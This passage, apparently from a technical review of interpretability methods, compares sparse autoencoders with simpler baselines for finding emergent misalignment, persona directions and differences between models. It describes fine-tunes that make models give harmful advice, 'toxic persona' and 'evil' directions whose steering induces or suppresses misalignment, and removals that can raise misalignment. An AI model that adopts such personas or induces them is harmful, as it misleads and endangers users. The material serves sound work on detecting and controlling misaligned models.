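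When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random set of the same size had no effect. Adding the directions to the untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, which may be the only reason it prevented misalignment. The work also covers only one model.

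### The misalignment direction of June 2025

Soligo and colleagues sorted a misaligned model's answers into aligned and misaligned ones, then subtracted the mean activation of the aligned answers from that of the misaligned ones to get a vector v. This didn't require them to describe a trait. Steering the original aligned model with v made it misaligned. Removing v from many misaligned models made them more aligned, including models trained on other data. They also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment.

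This is the strongest case so far for the grade "matched without the answer". Soligo and colleagues started with the same things as OpenAI, a fine-tuned model that misbehaves and a set of questions that reveals the misbehaviour. By about the same date as OpenAI, they had a single direction that can both cause and suppress the behaviour. The grade applies only to the direction's causal role, because defining a vector as "misaligned minus aligned" does not indicate a toxic character or sarcasm. The researcher still has to find out what the vector represents.

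The direction also seemed to be shared between models. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Soligo and colleagues found cosines mostly above 0.8 between directions from models trained on different harmful datasets. Those datasets all consisted of advice, however. Li and colleagues added datasets in the form of code and got very different figures:

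| Model | Datasets behind the two directions | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, odd aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

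The row with the same medical advice in two formats is the most telling. The content didn't change, yet the two directions came apart.

In GPT-4o, by contrast, the toxic persona latent became more active after training on either bad advice or insecure code. The SAE may have separated a shared part from the rest, whereas a difference of means includes everything that distinguishes the two groups of answers. Suppose both directions contain the same persona part, of length 1, and each also has a format-specific part of length 3 that is orthogonal to the persona part and to the other format-specific part. The cosine between the two directions is then only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. This is only a possible explanation, because it can't account for the negative cosines and the results come from different models.

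Li and colleagues also dispute the idea, common to both routes, that fine-tuning activates a character. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave their most malicious answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data (the correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73). Distance had no such effect when they used a system prompt to make a model evil. A vector extracted from an evil system prompt may therefore control emergent misalignment without fully describing it.

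Researchers have since used contrastive directions to look for where the change happens. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a direction for each of three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and traces it back to attention heads. Some of the candidate heads are in the same places in all three versions, and their activations are partly interchangeable. OpenAI's SAE could not have provided this information because it covers only one layer.

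### The routes on the same points

| | OpenAI's SAE | Persona vectors | Soligo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed at the start | The original model, a misaligned copy and questions that reveal the problem | The name and description of a trait | A misaligned model and graded answers |
| Directions found | Ten strong ones from 1,000 candidates | One for each trait described | One general direction, and some for particular kinds of misalignment |
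| Causal effect | Steering causes and suppresses misalignment | The same, for the trait described | The same, including suppression in models trained on other data |
| Main cost | Training on about 136 billion tokens, then steering tests on 1,000 latents | About 100 answers per trait | Sampling and grading answers |

In a separate test, the OpenAI team ranked the SAE's latents using only examples from the fine-tuning datasets, without the 44 questions that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents all ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million. Someone reading down that list could have suspected that a toxic persona was involved before asking the model any of those questions. They could not have confirmed it, because the steering tests still need questions on which the model misbehaves.

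A persona vector gives no such hint unless somebody has already thought of the trait. But evil is easy to think of, and Betley and colleagues had already mentioned a "malicious persona" when they discovered the effect. On the scale used here, the broad concept was known before the dictionary, and the latents made it more precise. By contrast, none of the three traits in *Persona Vectors* corresponds to sarcasm, although a researcher could easily build a sarcasm vector once the SAE had suggested one.

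Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did. Their view is useful evidence because they knew both kinds of tool, but it is a judgement about their own work, not a measurement. They also call their case relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could detect it, and they had the original model to compare with.

### Splitting a mean difference into latents

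Arditi and Chen combined the two approaches. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice and ran each model on the same medical questions before and after fine-tuning. Then they computed the difference, Δ, between the two mean activations at the last token before the answer. This step requires no SAE. They used the SAE only to interpret Δ, by computing its cosine similarity with the direction dᵢ of every latent i.

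A small example shows how this works and where it can mislead. Suppose a dictionary has three latents with unit-length directions: villain (1, 0, 0), sarcasm (0.6, 0.8, 0) and medicine (0, 0, 1). Fine-tuning adds two units of villain and one of medicine, so Δ = (2, 0, 1), which has length √5 ≈ 2.24.

| Latent | Δ·d | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Villain | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Sarcasm | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| Medicine | 1.0 | 0.45 |

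Villain correctly ranks first. Sarcasm ranks second because its direction overlaps with the villain direction, even though fine-tuning added no sarcasm. The ranking therefore only identifies candidates, and each one needs a causal test.

In Llama, the ten latents that Arditi and Chen judged most relevant had cosines between 0.079 and 0.134 with the real Δ. They include one for jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, one for psychological manipulation and one for scams. These cosines are small but unlikely to be chance, because the best of 131,072 random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space would reach only about 0.07. If the ten directions were at right angles to each other, they would together account for about 11% of the squared length of Δ, so most of what fine-tuning changed lies outside them.

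Removing those ten latents from a single layer still cut the rate of misaligned answers considerably and left the answers coherent, though some misalignment remained. When Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 latents in Llama, including all ten of these, were the same each time.

They were puzzled that the same latents also rose, though by less, in the model trained on good medical advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with this by comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same subject, which cancels out changes that any training on that subject would cause. They found the same kinds of latent in four open models. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced 62% misaligned answers, whereas fine-tuning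 had never produced more than 35%.

Their results also depend heavily on who reads the list. Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no evident connection with alignment. Vetter and colleagues read the explanations and chose about 30 candidates per model, looking for themes that the earlier papers had reported. A fifth of these candidates could induce misalignment.

As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200. The average rate of misaligned answers was at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents they had chosen. How much a latent's activity had increased did not predict how well it steered. The change in activity therefore produced a shortlist, and someone who already knew which themes mattered had to choose from it. Persona vectors require the same knowledge earlier, when someone describes the trait.

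The quality of the SAE also matters. In Llama, an SAE that Arditi and Chen trained only on pre-training text yielded far fewer relevant latents than SAEs trained partly on chats. OpenAI's SAE was also trained only on pre-training text and worked well, but it was 16 times larger and was trained on over 200 times as many tokens.

### Latents whose activity falls

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) uses the same SAE to examine the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Many of the important latents concern answering questions or giving sensible advice.

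The latent that fell furthest, #−1, is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent. When steered with it, every misaligned model gave less than 1% misaligned answers and less than 1% incoherent answers. All the other latents that restored good behaviour also made the answers less coherent.

Turning up many of these latents repairs a misaligned model, but turning them down in the original model causes little misalignment. Steering the toxic persona latent can both repair and cause misalignment. OpenAI therefore distinguishes latents that drive misalignment from latents that protect against it.

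A single persona vector can't make this distinction, because the difference between evil and harmless answers includes everything that increases or decreases between them. Subtracting that vector therefore weakens the villain and strengthens the assistant at once. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to think of the assistant as a separate character and build a contrast for it. Lu and colleagues did so in 2026 without an SAE, but OpenAI's list was public by then. The assistant result is better evidence for the dictionary than the toxic persona latent, because the researchers used the SAE to find something that the obvious contrast had hidden.

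OpenAI's other follow-up changed how to choose latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents whose activity changes most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Their alternative estimates each latent's contribution to a particular answer:

δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ) ((a − ā)·dᵢ)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's prediction error on the answer, which measures how that error responds to small changes in a. A latent scores highly if it is unusually active and more of it would make the answer more likely. For instance, if g·d = −0.5 and (a − ā)·d = 2, the score is 1. A latent with the same g·d but average activity scores zero.

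They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers from one misaligned model, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt, and ranked latents by the difference in δ between the two. More of the top 100 latents in this ranking could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than of the top 100 ranked by change in activity. This ranking can also be computed without the original model.

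This makes the dictionary method very similar to that of Soligo and colleagues, which also starts from aligned and misaligned answers from one model. The formula doesn't use the SAE's encoder, so it could score a persona vector just as easily. The SAE's remaining advantage is that it supplies two million directions to score.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing ran the same analysis on a model that sometimes validates a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. Surprisingly, the top latent was the same as for emergent misalignment. It responds to outraged political argument, and they named it "provocative". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they compared.

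Someone who treats evil and sycophancy as separate traits would have little reason to look for a common cause. A simple way to look for one without an SAE would be to compute a difference of means for each behaviour and compare the resulting directions. Researchers would still have to label any direction the behaviours share.

### When removing an "evil" vector increases misalignment

According to *Where is the Mind?*, OpenAI and the persona-vector team both found that adding their direction induces misalignment and subtracting it suppresses misalignment. *Intrinsic Guardrails*, a 2026 paper by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, appears to contradict this. They report that removing the "evil" persona vector pushed misalignment above 40%, while amplifying it brought misalignment below 3%, and they conclude that the vector acts as a guardrail. Vectors they extracted from the original chat model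 also worked in its harmful fine-tunes.

The conflict may come from what "removing" and "amplifying" mean. Removing a unit-length direction r from an activation x, as in the refusal experiments, sets the component x·r to zero, whatever its sign. Suppose r points towards evil and a harmless answer has x·r = −2. Removal then moves the activation two units towards evil. If amplifying means doubling the existing component, it changes −2 to −4, which moves the activation further from evil. The vector would then behave as a guardrail, even though adding r to the activation would still make the model worse. If Aneja and colleagues instead amplified the vector by adding it to the activation, this explanation fails and the results do conflict.

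Li and colleagues found a similar reversal with a misalignment direction. When they took the direction from the Olmo model trained on insecure code and removed it from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment rose significantly. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced misalignment. Anyone trying to reproduce a misalignment latent with a difference of means should therefore test addition and subtraction as well as removal, and report the sign of x·r before the intervention.

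## Finding differences between models by prompting them and reading the answers

In the rhyme and misalignment comparisons, most researchers who used simple methods already knew part of the answer. Model diffing removes that advantage because the goal is to find systematic differences between two models without specifying them in advance. The sparse dictionary and the simpler method therefore start with the same two models and the same general set of prompts.

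The alternative to a sparse dictionary here is a language model that reads pairs of answers and lists how they differ. Nobody tells it which concept to look for, so the method is untargeted, but it needs neither a dictionary nor access to activations.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026, first released in December 2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues use the dictionary in an unusual way. They feed the finished answers to a third model, the reader, and tag the text with the reader's SAE instead of training one on the models they compare. This works even for models available only through a paid interface. It also means that the SAE has access only to what the models write, just like the language model it is compared with.

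### Two ways to turn answers into a list of differences

The SAE pipeline has five steps:

1. Collect an answer from each model to every prompt.
2. Run each answer through the reader, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which latents are active on at least one token. The SAE, trained by the company Goodfire, has 65,536 latents.
3. For each latent, compute d = (share of model A's answers on which it is active) − (share of model B's answers on which it is active).
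4. Take the 200 latents with the largest differences. Have a language model write a new label for each one.
5. Have a language model merge these into at most ten hypotheses about what one model does more than the other.

If a latent for tables is active on 300 of model A's 1,000 answers and 50 of model B's 1,000, then d = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. To compare one model with several others, the researchers subtract the highest share among the others from that model's share.

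The language-model pipeline starts from the same answers:

1. Show a language model each prompt with the answers from both models, and have it list the differences.
2. Combine the lists in one of two ways. The first is to summarise them in batches and merge the summaries into at most ten hypotheses. The second is to convert each listed difference into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar sentences close together, then group the embeddings into ten clusters and label each cluster.

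The SAE pipeline tags every answer separately and compares the counts afterwards, so it can reuse the tags for any number of comparisons, whereas the language model has to read the answers again for each new comparison.

### Larger differences at a lower cost

Jiang and colleagues ran both pipelines on three kinds of comparison. They compared each of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. They also compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B, the model its language component came from. For the third comparison, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 coding problems, with and without a note that it was being evaluated or was in deployment. A judge model then checked every answer for each hypothesised property, and the researchers calculated how much more often the property appeared in one set than in the other.

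On average, the SAE hypotheses described larger differences than those from either baseline. They also required fewer tokens:

| Comparison | SAE | Language model with summaries | Language model with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading model against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Evaluation or deployment note against none | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

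The saving is about sevenfold when comparing ten models and about twofold in the other cases. These figures exclude the cost of training the SAE, which Goodfire had already done. They also count tokens processed by the reader and by Gemini 2.5 Flash equally, although their costs may differ.

The full lists of hypotheses show that the average difference is an imperfect measure of what a pipeline found. The paper's leading example is that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous requests and invites further conversation more often than the other models. In the SAE list, Grok-4 offered further help 46.3 percentage points more often than its closest competitor. The clustering baseline produced almost the same hypothesis, with a difference of 46.1 points, and another that Grok-4 acknowledges ambiguities and offers to reconsider, with a difference of 17.8 points. The main finding about Grok-4 would therefore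 have been found without the SAE.

The same is true of GPT-OSS-120B's tendency to use tables, with a difference of 38.1 points in the SAE list and 34.6 in the clustering list. The summarising baseline also mentioned tables, but it grouped them with numbered sections and headings in one hypothesis, and the difference dropped to 7.7 points. A pipeline can thus detect a distinctive behaviour but score badly because it combines that behaviour with common ones.

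The SAE showed some differences more clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases such as "Of course!" 50.9 points more often than any other model. The closest hypothesis from clustering, about friendly opening remarks, had a difference of only 13.1 points. The SAE list also included garbled characters in GPT-OSS-120B's answers, which were on neither baseline's list. Only the baselines' lists included factual errors and faulty reasoning in LLaVA-Next, though these differences were small.

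Jiang and colleagues also tested the pipelines on differences they already knew. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers in 13 tones, and separately took film descriptions labelled by genre. A grader gave 1 for naming the true difference, 0.5 for something related and 0 otherwise. The top SAE latents averaged 0.80 for tone and 0.75 for genre. GPT-5, asked to describe the main difference in a sentence, averaged 0.78 for tone and 0.90 for genre.

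The SAE's advantage was greatest when the task was to distinguish one model from nine others. More of its hypotheses passed the judge's check, and together they distinguished more of the target model's answers. When only two sets of answers were compared, the pipelines' hypotheses passed the check about equally often, and the SAE hypotheses covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the answers.

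### Changes over time and a phrase from the training data

In a separate study of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, Jiang and colleagues looked for latents that became more common with each generation. Later models discussed trade-offs more often, and they began offering personalised follow-ups with GPT-4.1. The researchers also looked for pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the answer, that increasingly occurred together. One pair suggested that newer models more often give objects human qualities when role-playing. A test on 185 new role-play prompts confirmed this, and GPT-5 did it almost every time. The study did not include a language-model baseline, so we can't tell whether the SAE was necessary.

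The search for pairs did beat a language-model baseline on the training data for Tulu-3, an open model. In 10,000 examples, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt often appeared with a latent for hope in the response. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct" at the end of worked solutions. Tulu-3 had learned to write this sentence, even in answer to some coding questions, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never wrote it. The baseline model read the same data in batches and produced 100 hypotheses, none of which mentioned this link.

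The phrase was already known, however, because the Tulu-3 developers had put it in their instructions to the model that generated the data. It is also a fixed string, so an ordinary text search can find it easily.

### A stronger baseline

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) tested the two approaches again. Neel Nanda is an author of both papers, so the second test didn't come from a rival group.

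Their language-model pipeline changes the clustering in several ways. Before clustering, they replace "Model A" and "Model B" with the same placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same group. They then count how many of the group's original statements point to each model, and discard the group if fewer than 65% point to the same one. This removes differences that occur often but favour neither model. The new clustering algorithm also doesn't force every comparison into ten groups.

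They also improved the SAE pipeline. The reader now receives the prompt along with the answer, because "yes, do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting them. The pipeline counts only latents that are active during the answer. It also produces 40 hypotheses instead of 10, to match the language model's output more closely.

Both pipelines worked from answers to 1,000 prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The researchers kept another 500 prompts for testing. For each hypothesis and each test prompt, a judge model saw the two answers in random order and chose the one that showed the behaviour more strongly, or neither. It was not told which model the hypothesis named. The researchers then computed

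frequency = (prompts where the judge chose an answer) / (all test prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where it chose the answer of the model named in the hypothesis) / (prompts where it chose an answer)

The frequency shows how often the difference is visible, and the accuracy shows how reliably it points to the right model. The score used in the earlier paper combines the two. In this notation, it is roughly

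difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This score can hide an important result. In one comparison, the hypothesis that a model gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, for a score of 0.034. The hypothesis that the same model gives shorter answers had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%, for a score of 0.73. The score makes brevity look more than 20 times as important as harmful advice.

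Three language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings are more subjective, and Kempf and colleagues recommend using them only to compare hypotheses with each other.

### Three comparisons, two pipelines

The first comparison, on emergent misalignment, was between Qwen2.5 7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The second used a Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is female. The third was between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025, and nobody outside Google had a list of the actual differences between them.

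The table gives some of the hypotheses and their results on the held-out prompts.

| Comparison | Hypothesis | Pipeline | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Fine-tuned model gives harmful or unethical advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | Fine-tuned model gives harmful advice, often as a simple or overconfident solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen | Fine-tuned model gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
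| Qwen | Fine-tuned model invents facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen | Fine-tuned model promotes aggressive growth strategies | SAE | 82.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma | Fine-tuned model invents facts | Language model | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini | Preview uses more tables | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini | Preview uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% |
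| Gemini | Preview uses more mathematical notation | SAE | 78.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini | Stable version prefers continuous narrative | Language model | 84.6% | 15.6% |

Both pipelines detected the harmful advice, even though it appeared in only a small share of ordinary conversations. On the scale used for earlier findings, the claim that the fine-tuned model gives bad advice rates as "matched without the answer". Neither pipeline provides information about the internal direction that causes the bad advice.

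Only the language model reported that the fine-tuned Qwen gives shorter answers, even though they averaged 68.1 tokens, compared with 495.8 for the original. A word count would have revealed this without any model. The SAE pipeline tends to miss length because it records whether each latent is active somewhere in an answer, and few latents represent an answer being short. In the Gemma comparison, the pipeline did detect shorter answers, through a latent connected with the end of a message.

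For Gemini, both pipelines found changes that Google had not documented. The researchers confirmed two of them by searching the answers for the relevant symbols. Tables rose from 0.7% of answers in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and mathematical typesetting rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The SAE pipeline identified the increase in mathematics directly, while the language model's output suggested it only indirectly, by describing the stable version as lacking advanced formatting.

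Kempf and colleagues conclude that the SAE and language model pipelines perform about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest, but that the language model describes behaviour more abstractly. Its average abstraction ratings were between 3.8 and 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE. More of its hypotheses also tended to pass a check against the data that produced them.

On Gemini, however, the SAE was more accurate than the language model, averaging 72.3% against 63.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. This was the only comparison between two ordinary releases, and the only one where the differences were subtle. The SAE may therefore still have an advantage in the kind of comparison an outside tester would most often want to run.

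The two papers conflict less than their titles imply. The second paper compares only two models at a time, and in that setting the first paper also found little difference in how many hypotheses were valid. Nobody has tested whether the SAE's advantage with ten models holds against the improved baseline. The second paper doesn't compare costs, so it neither supports nor weakens the claim about cheaper analysis.

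The researchers also tried a method with neither a dictionary nor a language model reading whole answers. At each token, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token diverged, and divided this by the models' combined uncertainty:

score = KL divergence / (entropy of model 1 + entropy of model 2)

A high score means the models disagree and each is fairly sure of its choice. The researchers sampled 20 short continuations from each model at the highest-scoring tokens. Most differences concerned formatting, such as whether a formula begins with one dollar sign or two. The SAE's low-level descriptions may therefore come from working token by token rather than from anything specific to sparse dictionaries.

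### A difference that the answers don't show

Neither pipeline found that the fine-tuned Gemma model assumes the user is female. Both instead reported side effects of fine-tuning, such as shorter answers and repetition. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model showed the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. The pipelines missed it because the WildChat prompts rarely elicited it.

Kempf and colleagues had a language model rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to bring out an assumption about gender. Only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. They sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models, and fewer than 7% assumed a female user. The models did not differ significantly, and the original even had a slightly higher rate. A larger test with 513 of the most suitable prompts from a set of nearly 20,000 gave the same result.

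The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

A pipeline that only reads the models' answers can't find a difference that doesn't appear in them. A better SAE for the reader model would not help, since the reader model would still get the same text. Prompts chosen to bring out assumptions about gender might help, but someone would have to suspect those assumptions first, which would make the comparison targeted.

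The other option is to examine the model's activations. OpenAI's toxic persona latent, for example, was more active even in some models whose answers scored zero for misalignment. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the gender assumption too, but they didn't test this.

### Differences found inside the models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did use activations in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. A crosscoder gives each latent one direction in each model. Standard training favours latents that help reconstruct both models' activations, so it is poor at finding features that only one model has. They therefore reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents for each model and shared the rest between them. A latent reserved for one model is not used to reconstruct the other's activations.

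They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Collecting the activations took about a day on three H100 GPUs, and training each crosscoder took another day on one. Labelling the latents took around 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment. The language-model pipeline needs about 1,000 queries to list the differences between two models, plus a smaller number to summarise them.

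Most of the latents reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. To find those that did, the researchers had the labelling model flag any latent related to a list of concerns, including prejudice, deception and censorship. They then steered the models with promising candidates. The training was unsupervised, but the researchers selected latents partly by what they already considered important.

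The table sets out the main differences and asks whether ordinary prompting had already shown them.

| Difference | Had ordinary prompting shown it? | What the latent added |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B | Yes. The model refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, and earlier work on forbidden topics had led the researchers to expect this | One direction that produces propaganda when added and franker answers when subtracted |
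| Separate narratives in Qwen3-8B about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad | Expected from the same earlier work, and easy to test with direct questions | A finer division of the topic, though not in every training run |
| American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Not in the main example, where the ordinary answer is balanced | A direction that makes the model assert American superiority |
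| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in the DeepSeek model | Expected, since the first comparison had already found it in Qwen3-8B | A second direction with similar effects |
| ChatGPT identity in GPT-OSS-20B | Easy to check by asking the model what it is | A direction that makes the model say it is ChatGPT |
| Refusal to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B | Easy to see by asking for song lyrics, but the researchers did not know of it beforehand | The idea of looking for it, and a direction that controls it |

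For Chinese censorship, the dictionary provided a way to control the behavior but didn't discover it. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that earlier work had suggested the ideological latents. They found the broad latent in every crosscoder they trained with reserved latents, but the narrower ones in only two or three of five, so a single training run could have missed them. Asking models directly about Taiwan or Hong Kong doesn't depend on a random starting point.

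Steering with the American exceptionalism latent makes Llama boast about the United States, but that doesn't show that Llama normally does so. Subtracting the latent's direction had no clear effect. The finding is therefore evidence of what the direction can make Llama do, and only weak evidence of how the two models differ in ordinary use.

The researchers checked whether each direction was specific to its model. They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate the direction, and steered both models. All the latents in the table received the top score for exclusivity, meaning that the translated direction did not have the same effect. The other model may still have the concept but represent it in a way that a linear map can't capture.

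The copyright latent is the best candidate for a discovery. Adding its direction made GPT-OSS-20B refuse on copyright grounds even to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model usually invented the requested text instead of reproducing it.

A single request for the opening of a Harry Potter book can show the behaviour. The crosscoder gave the researchers a reason to make that request. Using a language model to compare answers could also have revealed the behaviour, if the prompts had included enough requests for lyrics or book passages. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared their crosscoder only with other crosscoders, so whether finding this behaviour requires a dictionary remains untested.

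Their crosscoder also had no single latent that closely matched some directions that simple contrasts can find. They computed persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Llama and compared them with every latent. The highest cosine similarities were 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26, respectively. The evil vector overlapped with several latents, including ones for sadistic violence, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety measures. Ten shared latents together were still enough to translate each persona vector into one that worked in Qwen.

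A crosscoder should in principle be able to find a hidden assumption like the one in the Gemma model, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. But in preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their version can struggle to compare a model with a fine-tuned copy, the comparison the Gemma case requires.

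## Searching the data for what the dictionary pointed to

Some findings credited to sparse dictionaries are facts about text, such as wrong labels in a dataset, a word that gives away the answer, or web pages with the kind of material that a latent responds to. In principle, anyone can find these by searching the text, but a search of Tulu-3's training data for "I hope it is correct", for example, works only if someone already knows the sentence.

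### What each kind of search must be told

Keyword search returns the texts that contain certain words. The researcher has to supply the words, along with any synonyms and alternative spellings.

Semantic search needs only a description or an example. An embedding model e turns the query q and each text t into vectors, and the search ranks the texts by cosine similarity, cos(e(q), e(t)). A query about street protests can return a text that never uses the word "protest". Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, has cited semantic search as a good baseline in a model-auditing exercise.

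Token statistics compare how often each word appears in two groups of texts. A simple score for a word t is

s(t) = log[(share of group A's words that are t) / (share of group B's words that are t)]

If "she" makes up 3% of the words in group A and 0.1% in group B, its score is log 30, or about 3.4. A word that is equally common in both groups scores zero. The researcher supplies the two groups but doesn't have to name a concept. In a labelled dataset, the labels already define the groups. Token statistics are therefore less targeted than the two kinds of search, but they can only find differences that show up in single words or short phrases.

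### Punctuation that gave away the author

One of the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.82. Its automatic label was about statistics and measurements, but the latent was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers therefore looked at the last token of each text, the only one their probes used. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and human texts in a space.

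They then tried to find the same cue without the SAE. They ran the ordinary logistic probe for this task on about 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They averaged the probe's output over every occurrence of each distinct token and ranked the tokens by that average. The highest-ranked tokens were mostly punctuation, such as a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark. This method treats the probe like a latent by collecting the text on which it is most active, and a person then works out what the examples share.

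In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the paper, the researchers say they had thought only SAE probes could find such cues. Neel Nanda suggested the Pile test as a sanity check, and they were surprised that it worked. They still found the SAE much easier to use, because the website Neuronpedia already hosts labels and example texts for its latents.

They also expect the probe method to fail on some datasets, for instance when the misleading cue is only the second or third most relevant latent. Suppose a probe's direction is w = 3u + v, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors for punctuation and a polite tone. A token scores 3 for each unit of u but only 1 for each unit of v. The highest-scoring tokens will then all be punctuation, and the researcher may never notice the tone. An SAE could give each cue its own latent. The ChatGPT task may well contain more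 than one cue, since the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.975, far above the punctuation latent's 0.82.

Counting the last tokens in each group is an even simpler way to find this particular cue, and it requires no probe or language model. The researchers confirmed the cue this way. A researcher would have to think of checking the last token, but that is a natural place to look when the probe uses only that token.

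Other latents pointed to cues that are just as easy to measure. In three tasks about news topics, the best latent reached an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently by tracking text length. Its label, which mentioned mathematical and programming notation, was less informative than a word count would have been. Another latent, active on strings of numbers, identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUROC of 0.78, and the researchers list it as potentially spurious.

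The punctuation cue counts as "matched with the answer in hand", because the researchers already knew what they hoped to find. But this gave them little advantage, since someone who didn't know to look for full stops could have run the same test on the same probe and seen the same list.

### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

In the CoLA case from the first section, a latent and then a logistic probe flagged sentences that looked ungrammatical, though the dataset labels them grammatical. The latent had an AUROC of 0.76 on CoLA's labels. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked the flagged sentences by the latent's activity and, separately, by the probe's confidence that they were ungrammatical. "An example of these substances be tobacco" is in the top five on both lists.

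One of the latent's top five sentences, "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", is not a clear mistake, because many English speakers would accept it as a deliberate inversion.

To estimate how many labels were wrong, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences and took the majority vote, which differed from CoLA's label in 25% of cases. When CoLA's creators had native speakers check the dataset, they disagreed with the labels only 13% of the time, so the language models may have been too strict.

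Measured against the majority vote, the latent, the logistic probe and CoLA's own labels were all about equally accurate. Since the latent beat the probe on the mislabelled sentences, it must have done worse on the others. With a quarter of the labels wrong,

overall accuracy = 0.75 × (accuracy on correctly labelled sentences) + 0.25 × (accuracy on mislabelled ones)

Suppose a quarter of the sentences are mislabelled and both classifiers are 75% accurate overall. If the latent is right on 60% of the mislabelled sentences, it must be right on 80% of the others. If the probe is right on only 30% of the mislabelled sentences, it must be right on 90% of the others. In 1,000 sentences, the latent would then contradict 300 labels and be right about 150 of them, while the probe would contradict 150 and be right about 75. The latent finds twice as many errors, but half of the labels each classifier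 contradicts are correct. These proportions don't apply to the top of each list, where the classifiers are most confident and should be right more often.

No keyword search can find ungrammatical sentences in general, but the majority vote can, and it needs neither activations nor a dictionary. The researchers used it only to check a suspicion they already had, though anyone who wondered whether a dataset's labels were reliable could have started with it.

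### Removing gender from a classifier

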